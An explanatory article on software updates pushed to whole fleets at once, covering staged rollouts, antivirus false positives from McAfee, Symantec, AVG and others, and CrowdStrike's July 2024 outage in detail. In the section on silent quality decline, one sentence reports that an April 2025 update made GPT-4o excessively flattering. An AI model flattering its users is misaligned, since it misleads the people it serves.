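# Faulty centrally pushed updates that crashed entire fleets at once

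## What is a centrally pushed update, and why can one break every machine at once?

A centrally pushed update is a software change that one organisation prepares and sends over a network to many computers. The computers install it automatically, usually before their owners or users have looked at it. Antivirus companies, cloud providers and the makers of phones and web browsers distribute changes this way. The machines or software agents that take updates from one source make up a *fleet*. A fleet can be a cloud company's own servers, or it can be laptops, check-in desks and hospital workstations that have different owners but run the same security product.

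Pushing updates centrally lets a vendor fix a fault on every machine at once, but it can spread a mistake just as widely. Most other computer failures, such as broken disks and power supplies, happen one at a time, so an operator can switch to a spare. A faulty update reaches the spare too. In *Advancing safe deployment practices*, Microsoft says that change is the primary cause of reliability problems in its Azure cloud, apart from small, common hardware failures. In *Canarying Releases*, Google attributes a majority of its incidents to pushes of new programs or new configuration.

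### Code releases and content updates

A *code release* replaces the program itself, while a *content update* changes only the data, rules or settings that a running program reads. In an antivirus product, the code is the engine that opens files and compares them with known patterns, and the content is the list of patterns, which changes far more often than the engine.

Companies have tended to handle updates to a program's code very differently from updates to its content or settings. The American security company CrowdStrike installs a program called a sensor on each customer's machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a new sensor version went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to customers generally, who could keep parts of their fleet one or two versions behind. But Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company,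 told a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) that CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 content updates every day and, until July 2024, sent them to all customers in one session. Such frequent changes also occur outside security firms. *Configuration Testing* (2019), a paper on testing settings before they are deployed, cites a report from Facebook, whose engineers committed changes to configuration files thousands of times a day, more often than they changed code.

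### How a cautious release works

The slower route is a *staged rollout*, in which the operator releases a change to successively larger groups of machines and checks for harm between groups. The first small group is called the *canary*. The rest of the fleet stays on the old version as a control. AWS, in *Use staggered deployment and release strategies*, advises its cloud customers to start with a single server or container and then widen the release in waves.

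Operators hold the change at each stage for a *bake time*, because some faults appear only after a while or under a particular load. Microsoft reasons that office workers come online in the morning and gamers in the evening, so after a one-hour bake time only some of the change's eventual users have used it.

A *health gate* between stages is an automatic check on errors or performance that must pass before the rollout continues. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes one that every code and configuration change must pass to enter the company's production systems. Each check combines a measurement, such as the rate of failed requests, with a threshold and a rule for which stages it applies to. A fixed threshold catches large failures. For subtler ones, the engineers prefer to compare updated machines with unchanged ones over the same period, because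 traffic rises and falls through the day and would set off a fixed alarm when nothing was wrong.

When a check fails, most of Meta's systems perform a *rollback*, returning the affected machines to the earlier version. The configuration service that AWS documents in *Monitoring deployments for automatic rollback* also rolls back when an alarm fires or when there is too little data to evaluate the alarm. The second condition is sensible because a crashed machine may send no data. A *kill switch* is a narrower tool, prepared in advance, that quickly turns off one feature or update. All of these limit the *blast radius*, the share of machines, customers or tasks that one fault can harm.

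### A defect that waits for its trigger

Several large outages happened in two steps despite such precautions. First, a code release installed a *latent defect*, a fault that does nothing until some input or condition activates it. Later, a content update sent that input, the *trigger*, to the whole fleet at once.

Google's cloud outage of 12 June 2025 is a clear case. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page kept by an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report. On 29 May, Google added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether requests to Google's services are authorised and within quota. Google released the code region by region. The code lacked proper error handling, but the faulty lines would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout. Two weeks later, a policy change with unintended blank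 fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds, causing Service Control to crash repeatedly in every region.

The staged rollout had worked correctly, but a health gate detects only actual harm, and the flaw caused none until 12 June. In one respect the slow release contributed to the later failure, because it had put the same flaw in every region by the time the trigger arrived. CrowdStrike's outage of July 2024 followed the same pattern, when a content file activated a defect in code from February.

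Microsoft's engineers warn that "no configuration change is free of risk for activating a latent code defect". *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that maintain online services, includes ten faults of this type. In each, a feature flag (a setting that turns part of a program on or off) activates a problem, such as a memory leak, in code that is already running.

### Why content travels so fast

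Security vendors have a reason to push updates quickly. New malware can spread while a vendor is still testing an update on a small canary group, and machines outside that group don't yet have the new protection. Meyers told Congress that customers who choose to delay CrowdStrike's content run without the latest threat information.

Customers also want their own settings to take effect at once. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites, built a distribution system that brings a customer's new security rule to 90% of its servers within seconds (Cloudflare, 2026). Its staff used the same system for internal changes. Google's motive in the quota case was consistency, since a worldwide limit works properly only if every region has the same figures.

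These arguments justify a fast route for some changes, but not for every content update. After two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare concluded that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but rarely necessary. CrowdStrike's faulty July 2024 update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, which could arguably have waited an hour for a canary release to a small group of machines. Microsoft can still change all of Azure at once, for example to fix an extremely critical vulnerability, but it treats such releases as rare exceptions to a mandatory staged process.

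The other reason for skipping the stages was that CrowdStrike had not treated content as code. Meyers explained that this was because it was "strictly configuration information". That description is correct, but it is a weak reason to expect less danger, because data, including the blank fields in Google's policy table, determines which lines of a program run and what values they handle.

### How many machines a fault reaches

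A simple formula gives the size of the problem:

**Machines harmed = N × F(d + h)**

Here N is the number of machines in the fleet, and F(t) is the share of them that the update has reached by time t after release. Detecting the fault takes time d, and halting the release takes a further time h. The update keeps spreading during both periods.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000,000 machines and the team running it needs 15 minutes to detect a fault and halt a release. An update pushed to the whole fleet in one minute reaches every machine before the team can stop it. If the operator instead sends the update to 1% of the fleet and waits an hour before continuing, the team can stop it after it has reached only 10,000 machines.

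Staff cannot react fast enough to contain the one-minute push. If the update spreads evenly over the minute, the team would have to detect and halt it within 0.6 seconds to limit the harm to 1% of the machines. The table extends the example to slower reactions, and all its figures are illustrative.

| Release schedule | Reaction in 15 minutes | Reaction in 90 minutes | Reaction in 3 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
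| Whole fleet within one minute | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% for an hour, 10% for the next hour, then all | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Even spread over 24 hours | about 10,400 | 62,500 | 125,000 |

Releasing an update in stages protects a fleet only if operators can detect a fault and stop the rollout before the next stage begins. A fault that takes three hours to notice will reach every machine in a two-hour rollout. Longer stages give operators more time to react but delay the update. The size of the canary group, which receives the update first, also matters, because a very small group may show too few failures to stand out.

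The formula counts every machine the update reaches as harmed, but often fewer are. In Google's worked example, a defect makes 20% of requests fail, so with 5% of traffic on the canary, 1% of requests across the whole service fail. F should also count only machines that receive the update, which excludes any that are switched off during the release.

The formula also doesn't measure how long the harm lasts. In Google's June outage, engineers were investigating within two minutes and had finished rolling out a kill switch within 40. By then the bad data had been everywhere for most of those 40 minutes, so the kill switch shortened the outage but could not reduce the number of regions that went down.

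### Crashes, lost repair tools and silent decline

A fault's effect on a machine affects how soon people notice it and how hard it is to repair. People notice a crash quickly, as in the CrowdStrike outage, but repair may be slow because a machine that cannot start cannot download the corrected file. In that case, withdrawing the update protects only the machines that have not yet received it.

An update can also destroy something the repair depends on. In April 2010, a faulty McAfee update caused the antivirus program to remove a Windows system file. Rolling back such an update restores the old list of patterns but does not by itself put back the removed file.

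An update can silently lower quality while every machine keeps running. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, made the language model excessively flattering. Such an update can be easy to reverse because the machines still accept instructions, but d may stretch to days. KL and colleagues distinguish loud regressions, such as crashes and error spikes, from slow ones that become visible only after hours of traffic. Even the slow ones eventually change a metric that someone has chosen to measure. But a flattering answer arrives on time and without an error code, so a gate that checks only for crashes, delays and failed requests will let it through at every stage.

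## How did antivirus updates come to delete parts of Windows?

Antivirus products look for patterns called signatures or definitions. A vendor writes a signature after studying a new virus and sends it to customers with many others in a *signature file*, which the American company McAfee called a DAT. According to a McAfee user guide, the engine that uses these files can also run suspect code in an emulated computer and remove infectious code from legitimate files.

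A *false positive* is a match on a harmless file. The antivirus company F-Secure explains that this usually happens because the file's code or behaviour resembles that of known harmful programs. *False Alarm Test March 2017* (2017), by the independent testing organisation AV-Comparatives, states that no product is immune. Most false positives do little damage because the file belongs to an obscure program that few people use, but the scanner also reads the files that make up Windows.

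The product's settings determine what it does after a match. It can block access to the file, ask the user what to do, delete the file, or move it to *quarantine*, a storage area where it cannot run. Vendors and customers often automate deletion and quarantine because a real virus may spread while a person is deciding. If the match is wrong and the file is a Windows component, this automatic step removes something the computer needs in order to start.

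### McAfee, 21 April 2010

At 6 a.m. Pacific time (9 a.m. Eastern), McAfee released signature file 5958, which included a new signature for a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. On Windows XP Service Pack 3, the signature also matched svchost.exe, a genuine Windows file that runs many of the system's background services, including networking. BetaNews' *One very false positive* offers a plausible explanation. Malware often poses as a Windows service, so a signature for a rogue service may have to refer to svchost.exe as the program that launches it. File 5958 caused the scanner to quarantine svchost.exe itself.

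According to IT World Canada's *The McAfee update mess explained*, McAfee's scanner moved svchost.exe out of its normal folder and in some cases deleted it. Affected PCs then crashed and restarted repeatedly, and most lost their network connection.

McAfee confirmed that the fault affected only version 8.7 of VirusScan on Service Pack 3, though users reported scattered failures on other versions of Windows. The setting "Scan Processes on Enable", which checks programs in memory when the scanner starts, also had to be on. McAfee stressed that it was off by default. Centrality, a British network support firm, found that this was true of new installations of McAfee's management console, but that upgrading the console usually left the setting on.

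Kentucky Kernel's *McAfee update infects hospital computers* (2010) reported that staff at a university hospital in Kentucky noticed the problem at about 10:30 a.m., when it had already reached about 40% of the hospital's computers. By 1:56 p.m. Eastern time, Krebs on Security (2010) had published a McAfee statement that it had removed the file from its download servers for corporate users. Removing it did not recall the copies that customers' own update servers were already distributing. McAfee had released a corrected file, 5959, by shortly after 5 p.m.

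Nobody published a reliable count of the affected machines. McAfee first said that the update had affected less than half of one per cent of its enterprise accounts. After customers objected, it changed this to "a small percentage", according to CRN's *McAfee Revises Statement On Affected Users In Antivirus Update Flap*. An Associated Press report carried by eSchool News as *McAfee antivirus program freezes school computers* (2010) used online posts to estimate that thousands and possibly hundreds of thousands of computers were affected. Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs* gave early estimates of 30,000 to 60,000, while IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentioned guesses as high as 300,000. The highest guess may have been calculated from McAfee's percentage, because the company said it protected 60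 million business users, and half of one per cent of that is 300,000. But McAfee's percentage referred to accounts, and one account can cover thousands of PCs.

Although the share of PCs affected worldwide was small, many of the organisations that were hit lost a large part of their fleet at once. Commenters on McAfee's blog reported that the update affected more than 400 of 850 users at one site and 60–70% of the PCs at a medium-sized company. The commenters were anonymous and angry, but the Kentucky hospital's figure is of the same order. The losses were probably so concentrated because organisations tend to give all their PCs the same version of Windows, the same antivirus product and the same settings. CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem* reported that about a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island stopped treating emergency-room patients who did not have traumatic injuries.

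### Repair by hand

Companies used McAfee's management console, ePolicy Orchestrator, to send signature files to all their PCs. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, reported that the console appeared to have spread the bad file faster and could not undo it, because the affected PCs had lost their network connection.

Technicians therefore had to visit each machine. McAfee's instructions, which ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010) reproduced, went roughly as follows:

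1. Start the PC in Safe Mode, in which Windows loads only its essential parts.
2. Copy across a small file, EXTRA.DAT, that suppresses the faulty signature.
3. Restore svchost.exe from quarantine. If that fails, use a spare copy on the disk or a copy from another PC with the same version of Windows.
4. Restart normally.

The faulty signature had to be removed before svchost.exe was restored, because otherwise the scanner could quarantine the file again. Some PCs could not read a USB stick because that service also depended on svchost.exe. The next day McAfee released a tool that automated part of the work, but somebody still had to carry it from PC to PC.

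Steve Shillingford, head of the computer forensics firm Solera Networks, estimated that fixing each PC would take 30 minutes. A former McAfee engineer named Williams told SC Magazine it would take about an hour. The Register's *McAfee false positive bricks enterprise PCs worldwide* (2010) says one school district reported more than 5,000 affected computers to McAfee's support forum. At half an hour each, fixing them would take one technician more than 2,500 hours, which is over a year of full-time work.

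A few administrators avoided some of this. One of Bruneau's readers used a start-up script on the company network to copy EXTRA.DAT to every PC as it booted. This worked on machines where the scanner had not yet moved or deleted svchost.exe. Another reader sent each signature file to a group of test PCs before the rest of the company, and wrote that this had worked well.

### The gap in McAfee's testing

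On the day of the release, a McAfee spokesman said the new detection had "passed our quality testing" (Prince, 2010, *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*). A day later, the company's head of support, Barry McPherson, explained that a recent change to McAfee's test environment had let the faulty file through.

An administrator who attended a question-and-answer session with a McAfee engineer the following month gave a fuller account in 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010). A long-serving engineer had altered the test environment to match that of a government defence customer, and nobody had changed it back, so the tests did not show the problem on Service Pack 3. This account is second-hand, but it fits McPherson's statement and explains how the file could pass testing.

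Williams said that even the most basic testing would have made the error "extremely easy" to catch. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from the US government's computer emergency team, told users to install the corrected file before running any on-demand scan, which implies that an ordinary scan could also find the false match. If so, McAfee could have caught the error by scanning a clean copy of Service Pack 3 before release, even if the test PC had default settings and kept running.

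### Faults limited to one version or language

Three years earlier, a Symantec update had disabled PCs in China. On certain Simplified Chinese versions of Windows XP Service Pack 2, the company's Norton products misidentified two system files, netapi32.dll and lsasrv.dll, as a Trojan called Haxdoor. Virus Bulletin's *Norton FP trashes Chinese systems* (2007) reported that PCs failed with a blue screen at the next restart and that the problem affected tens of thousands of users. Other counts ranged from 7,000 PCs to the "millions" that Neowin's *Norton Antivirus targets Windows files on Chinese computers* attributed to the state news agency. The lowest figure is probably too low, because it matches the number of users who had contacted a single Chinese security firm for help.

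AVG's error of November 2008 affected the Dutch, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish versions of Windows XP but not the English one. In a statement reproduced by TechSpot (2008), AVG said that its program had mistaken one version of user32.dll for a Trojan. A Windows file can differ between languages, service packs and patches, so a signature may match the file in only one edition. A vendor that tests only the most common editions can therefore miss the error.

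AVG's program warned users about user32.dll and prompted them to delete it, and many did. Asking for confirmation gives little protection when users cannot judge the warning and installed the program to get such warnings. In March 2013 AVG made the same kind of mistake with another system file, wintrust.dll, and again left the choice to users. According to Softpedia's *The application incorrectly identified a Windows system file as Trojan* (2013), some users removed the file and then could not start Windows.

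### Updates that overloaded the computer

Trend Micro's faulty file of 23 April 2005 overloaded computers without deleting anything. The company had added support for UltraProtect, a tool that compresses and encrypts Windows programs. Computerworld Australia reported that on Windows XP Service Pack 2, unpacking certain files to scan them sent the computer into a loop that used nearly all of its processing power. As in CrowdStrike's 2024 outage, the file caused damage through the code that read it.

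Trend Micro (2005) stated that it distributed the file from 7:33 to 9:02 a.m. Tokyo time. The company estimated that customers downloaded it between 300,000 and 350,000 times in those 89 minutes, according to Virus Bulletin's *2.594.00 is not the magic number* (2005). Trend Micro began sending out a replacement at 10:51, almost two hours after it withdrew the file. The East Japan Railway company and two national newspapers reportedly had network problems. Trend Micro blamed insufficient compatibility testing, and its Australian managing director, Chris Poulos, described the testing procedure as "a game of speed".

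### When the correction cannot get through

On 19 September 2012 the British company Sophos released a signature that matched programs with an updating function, including Sophos's own updater. Sophos published a correction that evening, but some customers' update servers could not fetch it because the product treated the downloaded files as malicious. AusCERT's *An issue has been identified in Sophos Anti-Virus* (2012) reproduces the company's advice to switch off scanning from the central console, update the PCs, and switch scanning on again. This was much easier than McAfee's repair because the PCs still ran and could still be controlled from the console.

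The damage was worst where customers had set the product to move or delete suspect files. An administrator at a medical facility told the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of security problems, that Sophos had deleted a component of its health-records program, which then crashed whenever staff tried to open it. Sophos had also deleted updaters for other companies' software from hundreds of PCs there. Sophos's correction stopped new detections but did not restore the deleted files. Ryerson University's *Update to the Sophos Anti-Virus issue* (2012), posted on 16 November, told staff that some computers had still not recovered after eight weeks.

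Sophos had a 12-step test procedure. In a report summarised in iTnews' *Sophos pins anti-virus bug on human error*, Sophos blamed its faulty update on a mistake in code review, a misreading of the test results and "a mismatch in test environments". McAfee had also blamed its test environment two years earlier.

On 24 April 2017, the American vendor Webroot distributed a faulty rule for 13 minutes. In that time its product quarantined legitimate applications, including some Windows files. Webroot (2017) quickly corrected the classification on its own servers, but the files stayed in quarantine on customers' machines. It warned customers not to uninstall the product, because that would have made the files unrecoverable. Two days later it issued a repair tool, after testing it on a small group of customers, and on 28 April it was still working through about 80 support tickets.

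Microsoft's own Defender deleted files in January 2023. A rule intended to stop macros in Office documents from calling certain Windows functions instead removed shortcuts, the small files that open programs from the Start menu and taskbar. According to *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023), the deletions affected only customers who ran the rule in block mode. Microsoft had told customers to switch the rule to audit mode until it was fixed. The corrected update did not restore the shortcuts, so Microsoft wrote a script to recreate many of them and had reached version 5.0 of it ten days later. The computers still started and had a network connection, so administrators could run the script on all of them from one place.

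These cases differ most in how much of the machine still worked. When the update had removed something the PCs needed to start up or connect to a network, technicians had to repair them one by one. If the PCs still accepted instructions, they could be repaired centrally, though the fix could take days to write.

### What vendors changed, and why the problem returned

In 2010, McAfee promised several changes, including an *allow-list* of critical system files, held in its cloud service Artemis, that the scanner should never treat as malware. It also planned automatic controls on changes to the test environment and three rounds of testing for each signature file, the last by McAfee's own IT department. If the last round meant running the file on the company's working PCs, it was a small staged release. Customers would be able to submit a copy of their standard PC set-up for McAfee to test against.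 Sophos corrected the side effect in its engine that had produced the false matches.

Each of these measures deals with part of the problem. An allow-list of Windows files would probably have prevented the Symantec and AVG failures if it had covered every language and patch level. It would not have covered other companies' updaters, which Sophos's product removed, or the shortcuts that Defender deleted, which vary from one PC to another. It also would not have prevented Trend Micro's overload. In April 2012, two years after McAfee's promises, the company's signature file 6682 could crash its mail-scanning products, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee DAT troubles* (2012). Protecting svchost.exe could not have prevented this, because it was a different fault in a different product.

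The number of releases matters too. In March 2006, McAfee's file 4715 removed Microsoft Excel and other programs, according to eWeek's *McAfee Gaffe Causes Chaos*. In July 2009, another file disabled PCs that ran an old version of VirusScan, as Virus Bulletin's *Serious false positive hits users of old McAfee engines* (2009) described. If McAfee numbered its files consecutively, it issued 1,968 of them from 4715 to 6682, and at least four, or about one in 500, were seriously faulty. At nearly one release a day, that rate produced a serious failure about every 18 months. Better testing lowers the rate but does not reduce the number of machines that receive the next bad file.

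### The case for speed

The vendors were hurrying to protect their customers. Trend Micro rushed its 2005 file to defend against Rbot, a family of worms. After the Symantec failure, John Hawes of Virus Bulletin, a publication that tests security products, said that "occasional false positives are inevitable" when vendors must respond quickly to new malware.

Customers wanted speed as well. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said in 2010 that companies had routinely tested antivirus updates seven or eight years earlier but had since stopped. Centrality found that users of McAfee's console typically set it to distribute updates as fast as possible.

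This defence is stronger for some signatures than for others. W32/Wecorl.a was a relatively minor threat, so a delay of a few hours would probably have done McAfee's customers very little harm. A vendor can also automate a scan of a clean copy of each supported Windows version and run it before every release, however urgent.

Pescatore advised companies not to be the first to install any update. The administrator behind 404 Tech Support asked what would happen if everybody delayed. A fault that appears only on customers' machines would then stay hidden until the waiting period ended, and would affect all of them at once. Delaying an update protects machines only if others install it first and somebody monitors them, and the vendor is in the best position to arrange that.

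## What went wrong in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024?

On 19 July 2024, a content update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update had passed the company's automatic check, but it triggered a latent defect that had been in the sensor software since February.

### The sensor and the files it reads

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches each computer for signs of an attack. It includes a driver, csagent.sys, that runs in the Windows *kernel*, the core of the operating system that manages memory and hardware. Windows notifies the driver of events such as a program creating a file, and the driver can block harmful ones. An error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program, but an error in the kernel can stop the whole computer.

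The July update concerned *named pipes*, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. Attackers also use them to control software that they have planted on a machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the parts that handled the update:

- A *Template Type* works like a blank form for describing one kind of activity. CrowdStrike compiles it into the sensor, so it changes only when a customer installs a new sensor version.
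- A *Template Instance* is a completed form, which serves as a detection rule. Each field contains either a pattern to look for or a wildcard, which matches anything.
- A *Channel File* carries a set of these rules to the sensor. Channel File 291 carried the rules for named pipes.
- The *Content Validator* checks the rules in CrowdStrike's cloud before release.
- The *Content Interpreter*, which is part of the sensor, compares the rules with events on the computer.

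Insinuator (2024), a security research blog, explains that one field in a rule about network traffic might hold an IP address. CrowdStrike can therefore start looking for a new address or pipe name without releasing a new version of the sensor.

### Twenty inputs for 21 fields

On 28 February 2024, CrowdStrike released sensor 7.11, which included a new Template Type for named pipes. A definitions file listed 21 fields for it, but the sensor code that gathered information about each pipe event supplied only 20 inputs. The error was in the sensor code, which CrowdStrike later corrected to supply all 21.

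The mistake did no harm for almost five months because no rule checked the value of the 21st field. CrowdStrike ran a stress test on 5 March, released the first named-pipe rule the same day and added three more in April. The test rule and these early rules had a wildcard in the 21st field. Since a wildcard accepts any value, the interpreter never looked up the 21st input.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a real pattern in field 21. The sensor keeps the inputs in an *array*, a numbered row of positions in memory, each holding the address of one piece of text.

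```
Position:   1       2       3      ...   20     |  21
Contents:   input   input   input  ...   input  |  other data

^

end of the array

March and April rules:  wildcard in field 21  ->  position 21 never read
Rule of 19 July:        pattern in field 21   ->  position 21 read, crash
```

When Windows next reported a pipe event, the interpreter read position 21, beyond the end of the array (an *out-of-bounds read*). The number stored there was not a valid address, and Windows crashed when the driver tried to read from it. Microsoft confirmed this explanation in *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools*, using crash reports sent in by Windows computers.

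The memory directly after the array held a record of the first input, which began with the length of the input's text. The crash data that CrowdStrike published suggests that the interpreter treated that length (106 in CrowdStrike's example), together with some leftover bytes, as an address. The code did check for zero, the usual sign of a missing address, but this number was not zero.

CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to recover from errors in content, but it could not recover from this one because Windows does not let a driver catch this kind of memory error.

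CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes the mismatch differently, with the sensor expecting 20 fields and the update providing 21. Meyers likewise told the U.S. House of Representatives that the July update contained an extra input. Both accounts suggest that the error was in the July file. According to the full analysis, the new rule correctly followed the 21-field form, and the sensor supplied one input too few.

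On 20 July, CrowdStrike wrote in *Technical Details* (2024) that the update targeted malicious pipes that attackers were already using. It later described a less urgent purpose, which was to gather data.

### Why the checks missed it

CrowdStrike listed six findings. Five concern checks that were missing or too narrow, and the sixth concerns how the company released the file.

CrowdStrike's tools for building the sensor did not compare the number of fields in the definitions file with the number of inputs in the code. On the day of the outage, engineers wrote a patch to make this comparison, and they had it in use by 27 July. They found no other Template Type with the wrong number of inputs.

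The interpreter also lacked a *bounds check*, which confirms that a position lies inside the array before the program reads from it. CrowdStrike added one on 25 July, along with a check that the array is as long as the rules expect. It planned to deliver both to every affected sensor version by 9 August. The bounds check was probably the most important of the missing checks, because it would have prevented the crash even if every earlier check had failed.

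CrowdStrike tested the named-pipe template both manually and automatically before releasing it. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases on all supported versions of Windows, and the engineers who prepared them put a wildcard in field 21 in every case. They were checking whether the sensor raised the right alerts, and it did. CrowdStrike has since written automated tests that put a non-wildcard pattern in each field of every template.

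The Content Validator checked the July rules but passed the new one because a logic error made it treat all 21 inputs listed in the definitions file as available from the sensor. Meyers told the U.S. House of Representatives that the validator had been in use for over a decade and that the update "tested as clean or good". CrowdStrike first changed the validator to accept only a wildcard in field 21. It then scheduled a more general check for 19 August that would reject any rule using more fields than the sensor supplies.

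CrowdStrike needed to run the rule on an actual sensor to catch the fault. Further checks against the definitions file would not have helped, because the file was correct. The only named-pipe rule the company had run on a sensor before release was a sample in the March stress test that matched any value. It released the July rules because the template had passed that test, the validator had approved them and the four earlier rules had worked. The Stack, a technology news site, criticised the company for relying on a validator instead of trying updates on real machines. A single test computer running sensor 7.11 would probably have crashed soon after loading the file, since Windows programs routinely create named pipes. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule before release.

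The sixth finding was that CrowdStrike should have released the rules in stages. Customers could not do this themselves because they had no way to delay content. Running an older sensor version probably did not help much either. Sensor 7.11 was almost five months old by then, so many customers who stayed one or two versions behind would still have had the defect.

Symantec, a competitor, had adopted the main remedies long before the CrowdStrike outage. Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that questioned Meyers, noted that Symantec started releasing updates incrementally after its own faulty update in 2007. Symantec had also added automatic rollback and moved code out of the kernel.

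### Withdrawal and repair

CrowdStrike replaced the faulty version of Channel File 291 after 78 minutes. Only Windows machines that were running sensor 7.11 or later and were online during that time could have received it. Macs and Linux machines do not use the file. The dates below come from CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), except the last, which comes from the Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024).

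| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | CrowdStrike releases the faulty file |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike replaces it with a corrected version |
| 22 July | CrowdStrike introduces automated repair methods |
| 24 July | More than 97% of Windows sensors are online |
| 29 July | About 99% of Windows sensors are online |
| 7 August | Planned date for Channel File updates to resume after a pause |

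Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), published the day after the release, estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The estimate is not a count of crash reports, which cover only some of the affected machines. Microsoft later explained that it samples those reports, and only from customers who agree to share them. Although the proportion of machines was small, the outage disrupted airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres because CrowdStrike's customers include many large organisations that run essential services.

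CrowdStrike calculated the 99% figure for 29 July by comparing the number of Windows sensors online with the number before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so by this measure the fleet was back to normal. But the comparison includes machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still out of service that day could have been well above 1%.

Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed, because the file was still on their disks. Each time a machine restarted, Windows loaded the sensor's driver, which starts early so that it can catch malware that loads before ordinary programs. The driver used the faulty rule, and the next pipe event caused another crash. To receive the corrected file, the machine had to stay running long enough to connect to the network and download it. CrowdStrike therefore first advised restarting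 the machine, preferably with a network cable attached, because a wired connection is ready much sooner than Wi-Fi.

If the machine crashed again, somebody had to start it without loading the driver, delete the faulty file and restart it normally. Administrators of cloud servers could delete the file remotely by attaching the server's disk to a working server, or they could restore a copy of the disk saved before 04:09 UTC.

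Disk encryption slowed the repair. Many organisations use BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows, so that a thief who takes a laptop cannot read its files. BitLocker typically unlocks the disk automatically during a normal start, but when a technician starts the machine another way to delete a file, it may require a recovery key, a 48-digit number that is different for each disk. Technicians then had to look up the right key and type it in. If an organisation kept its keys on a server that had also crashed, it had to repair that server first. CrowdStrike published guides to finding the keys in several common management systems, and another for recovery without a key.

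Repair became easier over the following days. Meyers told the U.S. House of Representatives that technicians first deleted the file by hand, then used a USB drive that deleted it automatically. CrowdStrike later found a way to repair machines remotely, and Meyers said most of the recovery happened after that.

One such method used the sensor's own malware protection. On 23 July, CrowdStrike added the faulty file to its cloud list of known harmful files. This could stop the repeated crashes on a machine with a strong network connection, presumably because the sensor could then remove the file before the next crash. Customers in CrowdStrike's separate government clouds had to request the change.

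Criminals exploited the demand for repair instructions, and a customer who searched online for how to delete the faulty file could easily have installed malware. CrowdStrike found one group distributing a fake recovery manual that installed information-stealing software, and others offering fake sensor updates and crash-reporting tools.

### Was the file data or code?

CrowdStrike maintains that its rules are "configuration data", not code. Channel File 291 has a .sys extension, like a driver, but Windows does not run the file. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024), a reply to claims about the sensor's security, describes the interpreter as a fixed sequence of text-matching steps. A rule cannot create new steps, reserve memory or do general arithmetic.

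Critics answer that the rules still control what a kernel program does. Course slides from Simon Fraser University, which draw on an analysis by the former Microsoft engineer Dave Plummer, describe the rules as *p-code*, instructions that another program carries out. On this view, CrowdStrike could change the sensor's behaviour by sending new files, without repeating Microsoft's lengthy driver tests. Insinuator calls the rules "not directly programming code to execute", which is consistent with both views.

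CrowdStrike denies that it bypassed any tests. It says that Microsoft's certification programme tests each sensor version together with the latest Channel Files. That may well be true, but the programme can test only the files that exist at the time. Microsoft certified version 7.11 of the sensor months before CrowdStrike released the rule that crashed it.

The restrictions in *Tech Analysis* mainly address a different concern, whether an attacker could use the flaw to take control of a computer. The Chinese antivirus company Qihoo 360 claimed this was possible, according to SecurityWeek. CrowdStrike replied that the sensor uses the value only as text to compare with a pattern, and that an attacker therefore could not use the flaw to write to memory or control the program.

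Even if CrowdStrike is right that attackers cannot use a rule to take over a computer, a rule can still crash one. CrowdStrike also says the interpreter works only with its own inputs and cannot reach arbitrary memory. On 19 July, however, a field number in Channel File 291 made the interpreter read outside those inputs. CrowdStrike had intended such a limit, but the code it released in February did not enforce it.

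The critics therefore have the better argument about testing, whether the file is called code or content. CrowdStrike has conceded this in practice. Meyers told the U.S. House of Representatives that the company now treats content updates as code, which he did not believe was standard in the industry.

People also disagree about whether the sensor needs to interpret its rules in the kernel. Microsoft points out that kernel code cannot fail and restart like an ordinary program. It advises security companies to keep only a small component that collects data and blocks attacks in the kernel, and to process content elsewhere. Microsoft made a similar change when it moved the reading of font files out of the Windows kernel.

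Meyers defended CrowdStrike's use of the kernel, saying it lets the sensor see everything on the computer, block attacks and resist attempts to disable it. He gave the example of Scattered Spider, a criminal group that regularly tries to gain kernel access to turn off security tools. He also said that programs can crash outside the kernel, though he agreed that such a crash affects only the program. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* of kernel access adds that some ransomware can encrypt files through a type of disk activity that is almost impossible to hand over to an ordinary program for inspection.

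These are good reasons to have a driver, but weaker reasons to interpret newly written rules inside it. Antiy, another Chinese antivirus company, found in *Analysis Notes on CrowdStrike’s Library Loading and Rapid Upgrade Mechanism* that an ordinary Windows service already loaded and verified the Channel Files before passing their contents to the driver. Moving the matching out of the driver too would probably slow the sensor down, which would matter most when it had to block something immediately.

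### Release rings and customer controls

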